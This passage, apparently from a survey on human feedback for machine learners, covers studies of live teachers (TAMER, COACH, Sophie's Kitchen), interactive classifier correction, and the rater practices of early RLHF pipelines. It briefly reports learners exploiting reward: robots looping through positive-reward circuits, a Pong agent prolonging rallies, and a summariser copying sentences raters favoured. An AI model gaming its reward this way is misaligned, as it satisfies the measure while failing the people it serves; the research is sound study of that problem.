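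MacGlashan and colleagues derived that, when the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can fail to reach such a policy even with such feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

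### What silence means

When a teacher is silent, TAMER ignores the silence and COACH leaves the policy unchanged, but some teachers use silence as feedback. Loftin and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, studied how people train a learner when they can reward, punish or do nothing. Some used silence to mean that an action was right, and others to mean that it was wrong.

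A learner that knows a teacher's habits can learn from the teacher's silence. For example, a teacher who rewards 80% of correct actions and punishes only 10% of wrong ones is silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. If the learner initially thought an action was equally likely to be right or wrong, silence should raise the probability that it was wrong to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the teacher instead rewards 10% of correct actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones, silence means an 82% chance that the action was right.

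Loftin and colleagues wrote two algorithms that treat feedback as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wants, and take the teacher's strategy into account. In their user studies, both learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number. The task was a contextual bandit, in which each choice has no effect on the next situation. Results were similar with simulated teachers, both on this task and on tasks that need a sequence of actions.

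Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) developed the approach further in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that its model still assumes feedback does not depend on the learner's policy. A teacher who rewards generously at first and then stops because they are satisfied could therefore mislead the algorithm, which would still treat silence as a sign of error.

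### Reward as a comment

These results suggest that teachers are not trying to set a quantity for the learner to maximise. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested this directly in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. They asked whether teachers implicitly expect a learner to seek as much reward as it can get (the reward-maximising account) or to take each reward or punishment as a comment on what it has just done (the action-feedback account).

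The two accounts predict different feedback when a learner makes a mistake and then corrects it. Ho's *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback* gives the example of Eve, a four-year-old who tracks mud across the living-room carpet. Suppose her parents scold her mildly for the mud and praise her warmly for cleaning it up. If Eve wanted only to maximise praise, she would track in more mud so that she could clean it up again. Parents who expected this would make the scolding outweigh the praise, but parents who were commenting on each action would see no reason to.

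Ho, Littman and colleagues designed a virtual animal-training task for which the accounts predict different feedback. People judged isolated actions in the first experiment and taught an animal as it learned over time in the second. Both experiments favoured the action-feedback account. Later work on punishment between people is consistent with that account. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that communicates disapproval but imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does impose a loss.

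On this view, the robot wandered because the algorithm misread its teacher's feedback. The teacher meant each small reward as "fine so far", but the algorithm treated it as a quantity to accumulate. This explanation fits less neatly with the maze teachers who switched to punishment, because they changed their feedback once they saw that praise was not working. People may at first expect a learner to understand comments, then adjust when it plainly doesn't.

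### Beyond small mazes

The maze was small enough for the program to recompute the value of every cell about 40 times between steps. In a larger task, a learner usually has to concentrate on situations near its current one. When Knox and Stone (2013) imposed this limit, the robot's average time to first reach the goal rose from 93 steps to 272, with about 20 people in each group. They again suspect positive bias, because unvisited cells start with a value of zero, so mostly positive reward makes familiar cells look better and the robot stays where it has already been. With this limited learner, sending the robot back to the start did not clearly improve results compared with ending the attempt.

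Knox and Stone also added a pit nearer to the start than the goal was. In the version where both the pit and the goal ended the attempt, significantly more of the limited learners than of the thorough ones reached the goal ten times. Knox and Stone attribute this to the limited learner being worse at finding positive circuits. Better optimisation can lead to worse behaviour if the reward does not match what the teacher wants, but this comparison is based on only 30 people.

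Small groups also make the success rates uncertain. The original maze study had seven to ten people at each discount factor. When Knox and Stone ran one of its conditions again with 20 people, the success rate was lower, though the difference could easily have been chance. The arithmetic of positive circuits doesn't depend on sample size and applies to any learner that adds up reward over many steps and can put off the end of its task. It remained unknown how often ordinary teachers would create such a circuit in a task much larger than a 30-cell maze.

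## What people wanted to tell a learner and see of it, 2007–2015

Sophie's players tried to give guidance through the reward, which could not express it. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, looked for other things people wanted to tell a learner but could not express through a reward. They gave people printed emails, pens and a large table, and asked them to correct an email classifier in any way they liked.

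### Free-form corrections to an email classifier

The study used 122 emails that an Enron employee had filed in four folders: Personal, Resume, Bankrupt and Enron News. Two standard learning programs had sorted them in advance, one choosing the same folder as the employee 75% of the time and the other 60%. The printout of each email showed the predicted folder and one of three kinds of explanation: the rule that had applied, a list of words that counted for or against the folder, or a similar message from the same folder. Thirteen students with no background in computer science worked through the emails, thinking aloud, for 15 minutes with each kind of explanation.

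Amershi and colleagues' figure of about 500 instances of feedback matches the 499 remarks that Stumpf and colleagues coded in all, which include praise and expressions of confusion. Stumpf's team counted 331 suggestions for change. Most concerned features, the properties of a message that the program uses to classify it, such as whether a certain word appears.

| Kind of suggestion | Number | Share | Example |
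|---|---|---|---|
| Use different features | 175 | 53% | Look for "changes" and "policy" in Enron News |
| Change a feature's importance | 39 | 12% | Rank "payroll" above "year" |
| Extract features differently | 34 | 10% | Recognise web addresses |
| Combine features | 17 | 5% | Treat a first and last name as a unit |
| Use relations outside the message | 14 | 4% | File a reply with the message it answers |
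| Other, mostly changes to the algorithm | 52 | 16% | Allow rules that contain "not" |

Such suggestions carry more information than a label. A program given only the label Resume for a message still has to work out which of the message's words matter, while a person who says that "qualifications" is a good word for Resume supplies that directly. But the program must be able to use the advice. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that their two programs could take in 27% of the suggestions without significant changes, and another 24% if they had common-sense knowledge of which words belong to which topics. The rest needed new research. For example, one participant wanted a message in Enron News because the company's chairman had sent it, but the programs did not represent who held which job.

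The study shows that people can offer richer input, but not that this input would have improved the classifier, because nobody fed the suggestions back into the programs. The researchers had also asked for help, and chose paper partly because people comment more freely on something that looks unfinished. What people want to tell a learner depends partly on what they have just seen of it. Explanations that listed words prompted 69% of the suggestions about a feature's importance, and those that showed similar messages prompted 63% of the suggestions about combining features.

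The participants also made mistakes. They disagreed with the program's predicted folder in 28% of cases. Judging by where the employee had filed the message, they were right to disagree in 22% of all cases and wrong in 6%, so about one disagreement in five was an error. In another 22% of cases, both the program and the participant differed from the employee, who may have known something about the message that nobody else could, or may have misfiled it.

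### Feedback as one way to teach among several

Stumpf's participants corrected a program that already partly worked. In *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011), Kaochar, Peralta and colleagues studied people teaching missions to a simulated unmanned aircraft. At any time, teachers could demonstrate what to do, give feedback, provide an example of a concept or test what the aircraft had learned. According to Amershi and colleagues, no teacher relied on feedback alone, and teachers generally used it after teaching in other ways.

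That order makes sense, because feedback can only judge something the learner has already done. Sophie's players had to wait for the robot to happen on a useful action before they could reward it, whereas a demonstration shows the action at once. Feedback is more useful later, when the learner roughly knows the task and needs to refine its performance.

A hidden person produced the aircraft's responses, so it only appeared to learn. Researchers call this arrangement a Wizard of Oz study. It let teachers choose a method without running into the limits of a particular algorithm, but a person can understand a vague demonstration that a program could not. The study is therefore good evidence of how people prefer to teach, but weak evidence of which mixture of methods would train a real learner best.

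The same group again used a hidden operator in *Challenges to decoding the intention behind natural instruction* (2011), where Torres Peralta, Kaochar and colleagues let 44 untrained people mix methods freely while teaching a simulated robot a complex task. They criticized most systems for teaching robots for accepting only one method and needing an expert to set up each lesson. In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student*, Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues based their argument for mixed methods on how people teach each other.

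### Editing the classifier's reasoning

If people want to say which words matter, a designer can let them change the program's weights directly. *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2011) describes an email program that allowed this. Users could ask it nine questions, such as why a message was going to one folder and not another. Some of the answers were bar charts of words, with each bar somewhere between "Required" and "Forbidden". Moving a bar changed the program's estimate of how likely the word was to appear in that folder's messages, and the program immediately recalculated its predictions for the whole inbox.

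Suppose the program puts a message about computer systems in Resumes, and its chart gives "please" equal weight for both folders. A user who rarely sees "please" in messages from the systems group can lower the word's bar for Systems. The correction then applies to every message, whether or not it contains the word.

Twenty-two students without computer science backgrounds tried the program in pairs, so that they would explain their reasoning to each other. Each pair had 40 minutes to file 50 messages into five folders. The researchers counted an average of 29 obstacles per pair in recordings of the conversations, ranging from 7 to 66. Each pair filed only about 16 messages.

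Choosing a word to change accounted for 40% of the obstacles. The program used about 6,000 words, and pairs who failed to pick one often got stuck on the next choice too. Another 28% came from trying to follow how one change affected other predictions. When a pair concentrated on filling one folder, the program could begin sending nearly everything there, so a valid correction could make its predictions worse. Only 12% concerned which way or how far to move a bar.

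Obstacles were as common at the end of the session as at the beginning, so practice within the session did not help. Participants who started with less confidence in their ability to use unfamiliar software ran into more obstacles. In 42% of their requests for information, participants wanted specific advice about what to change, by how much, and what effect the change would have.

Amershi and colleagues, including Kulesza, later wrote that most participants in this study significantly increased their classifier's accuracy. Kulesza and colleagues reported no such gain in the 2011 article. They explained that they could not measure success objectively, because participants were filing strangers' messages and had to judge subjectively where the messages belonged. Participants gave their own success a median rating of three out of five.

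The article mentions two other experiments on accuracy. In an earlier one, correcting the program's reasoning made predictions worse for some users. In a later one, on a less subjective task, people who marked important features did significantly better than people who only labelled more examples. Editing a classifier's reasoning can therefore improve the classifier, but the study that documented the obstacles does not show that most people succeeded.

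In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tried to make choosing words easier. Their program, EluciDebug, used a selected set of words and showed those that mattered to a message as a word cloud. It sorted messages about familiar topics, such as hockey and baseball, which are easier to categorize correctly than someone else's office mail.

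The size of each word in the cloud reflected how strongly it favoured one topic over the other. EluciDebug used a multinomial naive Bayes classifier. If a word is ten times as common in the hockey folder as in the baseball folder, one occurrence multiplies the odds of hockey by ten, and two occurrences multiply them by a hundred. Folder size also matters, so the odds of hockey double if the hockey folder has twice as many messages as the baseball folder. EluciDebug showed both influences because users who see only the words may not understand why the classifier keeps putting messages in the larger folder.

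Kulesza and colleagues compared EluciDebug, which explained its predictions and let people edit the explanations, with a conventional system that did not show its reasoning. EluciDebug increased people's understanding by 52% and let them correct mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The second figure is a best case, but it measures the work needed to improve the classifier rather than how people felt about it. The comparison does not separate the effect of seeing explanations from the effect of editing them.

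### Understanding a music recommender

Another experiment varied what people knew about a system but kept its controls the same. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had 62 people use AuPair, an internet radio service with more than 36,000 songs, for five days. Listeners could rate a song, say it was too mellow, or tell a station to prefer garage rock.

Everyone attended a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. A randomly chosen half then received another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, including how it judged two artists to be similar and where it found the words that described them. Kulesza and colleagues tested understanding on the first and last days with six multiple-choice questions. For each, participants chose which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles. A correct answer added 1 to 4 points, depending on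 the person's confidence, and a wrong answer subtracted as many, so scores could range from -24 to 24.

The group with the extra tutorial scored significantly higher on both the first and last days. The difference remained when the researchers ignored confidence. Five days of use did not significantly change either group's average score, which suggests that ordinary use was a poor way to learn how the recommender worked.

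People whose understanding improved most over the five days were significantly more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. This is weaker evidence for transparency than the first finding, because it compares people by how much they learned, not by which tutorial they attended. A listener who enjoyed the service may have experimented more and so learned more. Kulesza and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that more transparency could make experienced users less satisfied.

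Satisfaction is a reasonable measure of success for a personal radio station because pleasing the listener is close to the system's purpose. It would be a poor measure for an email classifier, which can please its user and still lose important messages. Much of the support for richer controls comes from evidence of user satisfaction. Amershi and colleagues describe a film website that let people ask for a film like a recommended one but "less violent". In a user study, 89% of participants liked the feature and 79% wanted the site to keep it. Those figures show that people valued the added control, but not that it led to better recommendations.

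### Showing a teacher what the learner is unsure of

AuPair's extra tutorial explained the system before people used it, whereas Thomaz and Breazeal designed Sophie's gaze to show the robot's current state while someone taught it. Before acting, Sophie found all the actions whose estimated values were nearly equal to the best and looked for one second at the object each involved. If three actions on three different objects were nearly tied, it hesitated for three seconds. As training separated the values, Sophie spent less time looking and acted sooner.

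Thomaz and Breazeal intended the hesitation to show the teacher when guidance would be useful and leave time to give it. They expected this to improve both the teacher's understanding and the robot's learning, but their 2005 article describes the follow-up study as still in progress, so it offers a design and a prediction. Even if teachers gave more guidance during a long gaze, the pause alone might explain the increase. A fair test would compare the gaze with an equally long pause in which the robot looked at nothing in particular.

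Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz argue in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* that a robot can also reveal its uncertainty by asking questions. Their humanoid robot, Simon, learned names for arrangements of coloured paper shapes. A simpler task, learning the word "red", shows how Simon chose its questions.

1. The teacher shows a small red circle and says that it is an example. The word could mean red, small, circular or any combination of these, which leaves seven possibilities.
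2. The teacher shows a small green circle and says that it is not an example. Only the four possibilities that include red remain.
3. A large red circle is an example, so size does not matter. The word means either "red" or "red circle".
4. Simon asks about a red square, because the two remaining possibilities give different answers.

The robot Simon could not speak, so it asked questions by pointing to the position of one shape, looking towards a group of replacement shapes, and lighting its ears in the colour it wanted. It shrugged when the teacher tested it with an arrangement that its remaining hypotheses classified differently. A comparison group taught a version of Simon that neither asked questions nor shrugged. In this pilot, Chao and colleagues saw signs that the questions and gestures could make teaching more accurate and efficient, but also that teachers might find the interaction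 unbalanced.

Cakmak and colleagues (2010) studied that imbalance. According to Amershi and colleagues, teachers found a constant stream of questions annoying, and some said they had begun to "turn their brain off" or had lost track of what they were teaching. These are self-reports of how the experience felt, and they do not establish that the teachers' answers became less accurate.

Constant questions did not obviously harm the robot's learning. Cakmak and colleagues also tested versions that asked only under certain conditions or only when the teacher invited a question. Both learned as fast as the robot that asked constantly, and teachers preferred them, especially the one that waited for an invitation. Perhaps a teacher who has stopped following the lesson can still answer simple questions about paper shapes correctly. The teachers' preference was reason enough to ask fewer questions,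 but the result does not show that annoyance produces bad training data.

### Why each display needs its own test

Some displays did improve the trained system. Amershi and colleagues describe experiments with CueFlik, a program that people train to recognise a kind of image. People who saw only the program's current best and worst matches for the category trained significantly better classifiers than people who saw every image in ranked order. People did better still with a version that summarised the classifier's quality while offering useful images to label. In another experiment, people who could undo their changes and return to earlier versions trained better classifiers in the same amount of time.

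Showing people more information does not always help, as Rosenthal and Dey (2010) found when they tested what a system should show someone it asks for a label. They varied the context around the item, explanations of that context, the system's prediction, and its uncertainty about the prediction. In one study, people sorted strangers' emails and judged whether strangers could be interrupted. In the other, they labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. Amershi and colleagues report that labels in both studies were most accurate when people saw enough context and the system's prediction, but not its uncertainty.

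A designer who showed labellers the learner's uncertainty, assuming that more transparency means better labels, would have chosen the wrong display. Sophie's gaze relied on the idea that teachers should know when the robot is unsure, but someone labelling an item already knows that it needs a label. An uncertainty estimate tells them that the prediction may be wrong, but not which label is right. It might make people doubt good predictions or spend effort interpreting a number. Amershi and colleagues do not say which explanation is correct or how large the effect was.

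The result also does not show that uncertainty is useless in other tasks. Seeing the learner's uncertainty could help a teacher decide when to step in, even if it might distract someone deciding whether an email is about work.

Even the part of the display that helped, the system's prediction, needs checking in a way that overall accuracy can hide. Consider an invented case in which a system is right about 80 items out of 100. Without seeing its predictions, a person labels 80% of both the easy and the difficult items correctly. With the predictions in view, the person agrees with them more often:

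| Correct labels | System right (80 items) | System wrong (20 items) | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Prediction shown | 76 | 12 | 88 |

The labels are better overall, but the person now corrects 12 of the system's mistakes instead of 16, and the system could learn the most from those corrections. Anyone testing such a display, including the model-written critiques that developers later showed to raters, therefore has to report accuracy separately for the items the system gets wrong.

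## How the first language-model pipelines treated raters, 2017–2022

Five papers set the pattern for the rater's job in language-model training. Christiano and colleagues developed the method of training from human preferences on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text, training models to continue stories in a given style and summarise news articles and Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reworked it to get better summaries. Ouyang and colleagues extended it to the varied requests that InstructGPT handles, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used it to train a general assistant.

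| Project | Raters | What they saw | What they entered | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors | Two clips of 1–2 seconds | Left, right, tie or "can't tell" | Live |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company | A text and four continuations or summaries | The best of the four | Live, with some runs on judgements collected in advance |
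| Stiennon and colleagues | Contractors from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | A post and two summaries | A point on a 9-point scale between the two | Large batches |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale | A prompt and four to nine answers | A ranking | Batches, mostly of answers from early models |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers | A prompt and two answers | The more helpful or more harmless answer | Weekly updates |

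*Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up to the last of these projects, adds that the developers collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For harmlessness, they also asked raters to "red team" the model by writing prompts likely to draw a harmful answer. The raters' job changed quickly, and by December 2022 the developers were training their initial assistant on human judgements of helpfulness alone and using human judgements of harm only to build models for comparison. Current practice differs from what the five papers describe because of later changes such as direct preference optimisation.

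### Judging a clip without its history

The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds on a typical comparison. Before judging clips from an Atari game, they had to play the game for five minutes, and their instructions said they would be trying to teach an AI to play it. But the instructions also said not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, and to judge only what happened in the clip.

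This advice works against two habits of live teachers. MacGlashan and colleagues had found that people judge an action against the learner's past performance, but a contractor watching a two-second clip saw very little of that. Knox and Stone had argued that teachers already consider where an action will lead when they give a reward. The 2017 learner added up future rewards itself, so if a contractor also allowed for the future, it would have been counted twice. Christiano and colleagues gave neither of these as a reason for the instruction.

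They also avoided the positive circuits that kept Knox and Stone's robots wandering, and again gave a different reason. They made each task continuous by removing the signals that end an attempt, much as Knox and Stone had done by sending their robot back to the start. They said they were concerned that the agent could learn about the task from the end of an attempt, when it was supposed to learn only from people. Language-model training avoids positive circuits differently. In the systems of Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, the reward model scores a complete answer once, so the language model cannot collect a little positive reward at every step.

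### Why scores gave way to comparisons

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare two clips much more consistently than they could score one. Performance in tests with simulated raters was a weaker reason, because training on comparisons worked much better than training on scores for the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better for the Atari games.

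In an early version of their system, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters for a score from 1 to 10 and found three problems. Good raters often used the scale differently, so the developers had to adjust the scores before combining them. Many scores clustered on values such as 7 and 8, so a careless rater could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training because raters adjusted to the changing model's outputs.

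This last problem closely resembles what MacGlashan and colleagues had found with their virtual dog. Suppose a rater gives a mediocre summary a 6 at the start of training, when most summaries are poor, and a 4 at the end, when most are good. A reward model fitted to all the scores would have two different targets for summaries of the same quality. If the rater instead compares two summaries in one sitting, the stricter standard lowers both by about the same amount and leaves the preference unchanged.

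Ziegler and colleagues mention the drift in an appendix but give no numbers, so its size is unknown. Still, the observation shows that policy-dependent feedback had occurred in a language-model pipeline by 2019, and that the developers had noticed it and switched to a format that limits the damage.

### The trouble with live collection

Live collection had one clear technical advantage, because a reward model fitted to a model's early outputs may misjudge its later ones. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. These tests used simulated raters, so the advantage came from having judgements of recent behaviour, not from a person watching the agent improve and teaching it differently.

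Ziegler and colleagues therefore built a live system, which collected raters' judgements of text while the language model trained. It kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for raters, paused training whenever the answers fell behind schedule, and refitted the reward model 19 times. For the story styles, this worked no better than collecting every judgement in advance. For Reddit summaries, raters preferred the live-trained model in 71% of cases according to the paper's main text, but 64% according to its results table.

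This made the system complicated, and a fault in any part stopped the whole run. To find a fault, the developers often had to switch to stored data and then switch back. Their third difficulty was checking the raters' work. Scale AI tested its freelancers by mixing in questions on which several trusted raters had already agreed. These test questions came from the original language model, so they became recognisable as training changed the model's writing. In principle, a rater could be careful only with the test questions. Even when Scale identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

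The trained model mostly copied its summaries, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were also saving time, since checking that a sentence is copied is quicker than checking that a paraphrase is true. They said live collection made this hard to catch.

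Evidence from the following year supports that suspicion better for Reddit posts than for news. Stiennon and colleagues' raters also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. The researchers examined the 20 judgements, in a sample of 143, where this preference was strongest. In these cases, 13 of the human-written summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article, so the raters had good reasons. On Reddit posts, summaries made by simple copying did poorly, whereas in 2019 raters had preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. Better-trained raters probably account for some of that reversal, but the researchers had also filtered out very short human-written summaries, which tended to be bad.

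An accident during the 2019 project shows another weakness of the raters' position, which is that they had no way to stop the training. A programming error reversed the reward, so the model learned to write what raters liked least. Their instructions told them to reject sexually explicit text, and the model was soon writing nothing else. The raters still had to choose one of the four texts each time, however bad all four were. The developers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line.

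### What the move to batches gained and removed

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the right compromise was to alternate between collecting batches of judgements and training the model. This gave developers more time to check the judgements before using them.

Stiennon and colleagues adopted this plan but worked much more closely with their raters. New raters went through paid training in which, for some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough were kept on. The researchers paid raters by the hour, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a rater by video call. They drew between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool so they could measure agreement, and dismissed the raters who did worst.

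The researchers also had raters read each summary before seeing the post and write down what it seemed to mean. This step exposed ambiguities that someone who already knows the post can easily miss. Raters then used the 9-point scale to show how confident they were that one summary was better, but the reward model learned only which summary they preferred. The researchers used the confidence ratings mainly to choose reliable comparisons for testing. They also tried leaving low-confidence judgements out of the training data, but this made the reward model worse.

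Stiennon and colleagues' raters got feedback on their work from the researchers, whereas live teachers get it from the learner. This feedback taught the raters to judge as the researchers did. They could become more consistent, but they could not find out which judgements had helped the model or what it still got wrong. Sophie's players had given more feedback once they saw that it was working, and collecting ratings in batches removed that motivation. It also meant that researchers no longer had to interpret silence, because paid raters answer every question.

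The raters of 2017 and 2019 did not see much of the learner either. They judged a stream of outputs without any display of the model's progress, and the drifting scores are the main sign that they noticed it changing. Bai and colleagues later shortened the interval again by updating the reward model and the assistant every week with new judgements. A rater who stayed for several weeks might have noticed the assistant improve, but could not have connected the improvement to any particular answer.

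Stiennon and colleagues knew that raters might change over a long project, a problem they called "labeler drift". In most batches they included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of an early model, and tracked how often raters preferred the model's. That rate stayed roughly constant, which is reasonable evidence against a large shift in the raters' standards, but the check would easily miss carelessness. If raters who normally preferred the model's summary 40% of the time began to answer one question in five at random, the rate would rise only to 42% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 50%).

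### How often raters agreed

Christiano and colleagues reported no agreement rate, but they found that on most Atari games, contractors' comparisons were often about as useful as 40% fewer comparisons from a simulated rater that made no mistakes. They suggested that this may have been due to errors, inconsistency between contractors, or the uneven pace at which contractors worked.

The published agreement rates for the next three projects are hard to compare directly, because two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time when picking the best of four texts and 50% of the time when picking the better of two. The last column therefore adjusts each rate for chance, using (agreement - chance)/(1 - chance), so that 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

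| Project | Who was compared | Agreement | Distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries, best of four | Two researchers | 61% | 48% |
| | Researcher and rater | 38% | 17% |
| | Two raters | 46% | 28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries, better of two | Two researchers | 73% | 46% |
| | Researcher and rater | 77% | 54% |
| | Two raters | 72% | 44% |
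| Ouyang and colleagues, answers to varied prompts | Two raters who supplied training data | 72.6% | 45% |
| | Two raters who did not | 77.3% | 55% |

The 2019 figures come from the paper's appendix, which gives 46% as the agreement between pairs of raters. The main text instead gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters.

After the correction, researchers agreed with each other about as much in 2020 as in 2019, which suggests that summaries had not become much easier to judge, while agreement between researchers and raters tripled. The correction is rough because choosing among four texts is harder than choosing between two, and the projects compared summaries from different models. Still, the increase is large enough to suggest that the new way of working with raters helped. Stiennon and colleagues introduced batches and closer contact at the same time, so their results cannot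 show how much each contributed.

Researchers also agreed with each other less on harder comparisons, about 65% of the time on the hardest and 80% on the easiest. They agreed 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, or one may have given way. Taking the majority view of three raters raised raters' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

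Ouyang and colleagues chose their raters with a screening test for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful answers. The raters with the higher agreement rate in the table had not taken this test, so screening did not produce higher agreement. That was not its purpose, and raters chosen for their awareness of different points of view might well disagree more.

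The raters' rankings were an efficient way to collect data, since ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. But the comparisons are not independent, because a rater who misreads the prompt may get many of them wrong at once. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons within a ranking were highly correlated, and that a reward model trained on them as separate items overfitted, learning details of its training data that did not carry over to new answers. They solved this by processing each ranking as a single unit.

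High agreement between raters does not show that they are right, because raters who share a bias will agree with each other. It is also weak evidence of whether one person would give the same answer twice, which researchers later tested by repeating questions.

### Did the developers ignore earlier research?

The 2017 paper engages more than the others with research on live teachers. Christiano and colleagues cite TAMER, COACH and an experiment in which a person trained the controller of a prosthetic arm. They object that COACH and the prosthesis controller learned only while a person was giving feedback, which would take too much human time at scale, and that TAMER had learned much simpler tasks than theirs. They do not mention the COACH researchers' finding that feedback depends on the learner's performance, and they cite neither the Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen studies nor Amershi and colleagues'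 review.

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge a "long history" of learning reward models from people through interaction, but neither they nor Stiennon and colleagues cite any of these studies of live teachers. The related-work section of Ouyang and colleagues' paper doesn't mention them either. The three papers draw instead on research about human feedback in translation, dialogue and summarisation. Some of that research also examined the people giving the feedback. In 2018, for example, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues studied how reliable human judgements of translations are.

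A team may have known of a finding it did not cite. Paul Christiano co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers and the InstructGPT paper, so each later team included someone who knew of TAMER and COACH.

The developers acted on several of the problems that earlier researchers had found, usually after running into them. Asking raters to compare outputs dealt with inconsistent and drifting scores. Paid training, chat rooms and video calls gave raters a way to ask questions and object. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but found that this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. They switched to more specific questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content.

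Early researchers set aside other kinds of feedback because of cost or scale. Direct human reward was too expensive from the start. The reward model made feedback affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent took about $36 of human work at the American minimum wage and $25 of computing. Text was slower to judge. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of raters' time, and they left edits, demonstrations and written explanations to future work. Ziegler and colleagues had already made a good case for written criticism, which was that two people may disagree about which of a summary's faults is worst, but each is likely to accept that the other has found a real fault.

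The 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers do not discuss three other findings: teachers' use of reward as guidance, their tendency to praise a poor learner, and the effect of seeing what the learner has learned. The researchers may not have known of this work, or may have thought it irrelevant to their design. The tendency to praise was largely irrelevant, because a comparison cancels any bonus given equally to both options. The design left no opportunity for the other two, because raters who choose between finished texts cannot direct the next one, and raters who never see the learner's progress cannot respond to it. This prevents some errors, but it also gives up the benefits that Thomaz and Breazeal found when they gave players a separate channel for guidance.

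It is therefore fair to say that the 2019 and 2020 papers ignored the literature on live teachers, but not that the researchers ignored their raters.

### Two calls to study the people

Some of the developers called for more research on people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, argued that training AI to do what people want raises questions about human rationality, emotion and bias that only experiments can answer. Irving also co-wrote the 2019 paper on stories and summaries, and Askell later worked on both InstructGPT and the helpful and harmless assistant. In an announcement with the same title, Irving and Askell said OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists.

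*OpenAI on why we need social scientists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage objecting that safety research often uses simple video games, robots and grid worlds. Problems on the human side may appear only in more realistic settings, such as an ordinary-language discussion of questions that involve values. The passage therefore argues against delaying experiments on people until machine learning can handle such discussions. The same reasoning calls for caution about the older findings, because a study of people rewarding a robot in a 30-cell maze could miss the problems that matter most for language models, or find some that never arise with them.

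In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticised modelling human choices with a Boltzmann distribution, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula, with its assumption of random errors, to choices among more than two options. They argued that a realistic model would have to be personal, contextual and dynamic, because experts and beginners differ in what they can judge reliably, a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and people's knowledge, energy and motivation change as they work.

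Lindner and El-Assady call for attention to human teachers and present an agenda of 18 research questions, with no experiments of their own. One question is which factors vary over time and with the interaction. Earlier studies had already partly answered it. MacGlashan and colleagues had measured one such factor, the learner's own performance, in 2017, and the Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen studies had recorded how feedback rose and fell. Lindner and El-Assady cite TAMER and a review of learning from human social feedback, but none of these three studies. Amershi and colleagues had warned in 2014 that separate fields might repeat each other's work.

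Lindner and El-Assady concede that developers use simple models of people to make learning tractable, and that realistic models will probably make it harder. The pipeline developers had kept the simple formula and tried to make their raters fit it better, through training, supervision and easier questions. This can reduce confusion and disagreement about the task, but it helps less when a well-trained rater is tired or when all the raters share the same bias.

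## Tired and inconsistent raters, 2020–2026

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues wrote in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (2023) that they knew of no study that had tried to measure fatigue in people giving feedback to a reinforcement learner. They still expected fatigue to matter, because a project may need more labels if its raters grow careless. Researchers have since published several figures on unreliable raters, but few concern tiredness.

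### Four problems with one name

People use "fatigue" for at least four problems, and detecting each one takes different data.

| Problem | What happens | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
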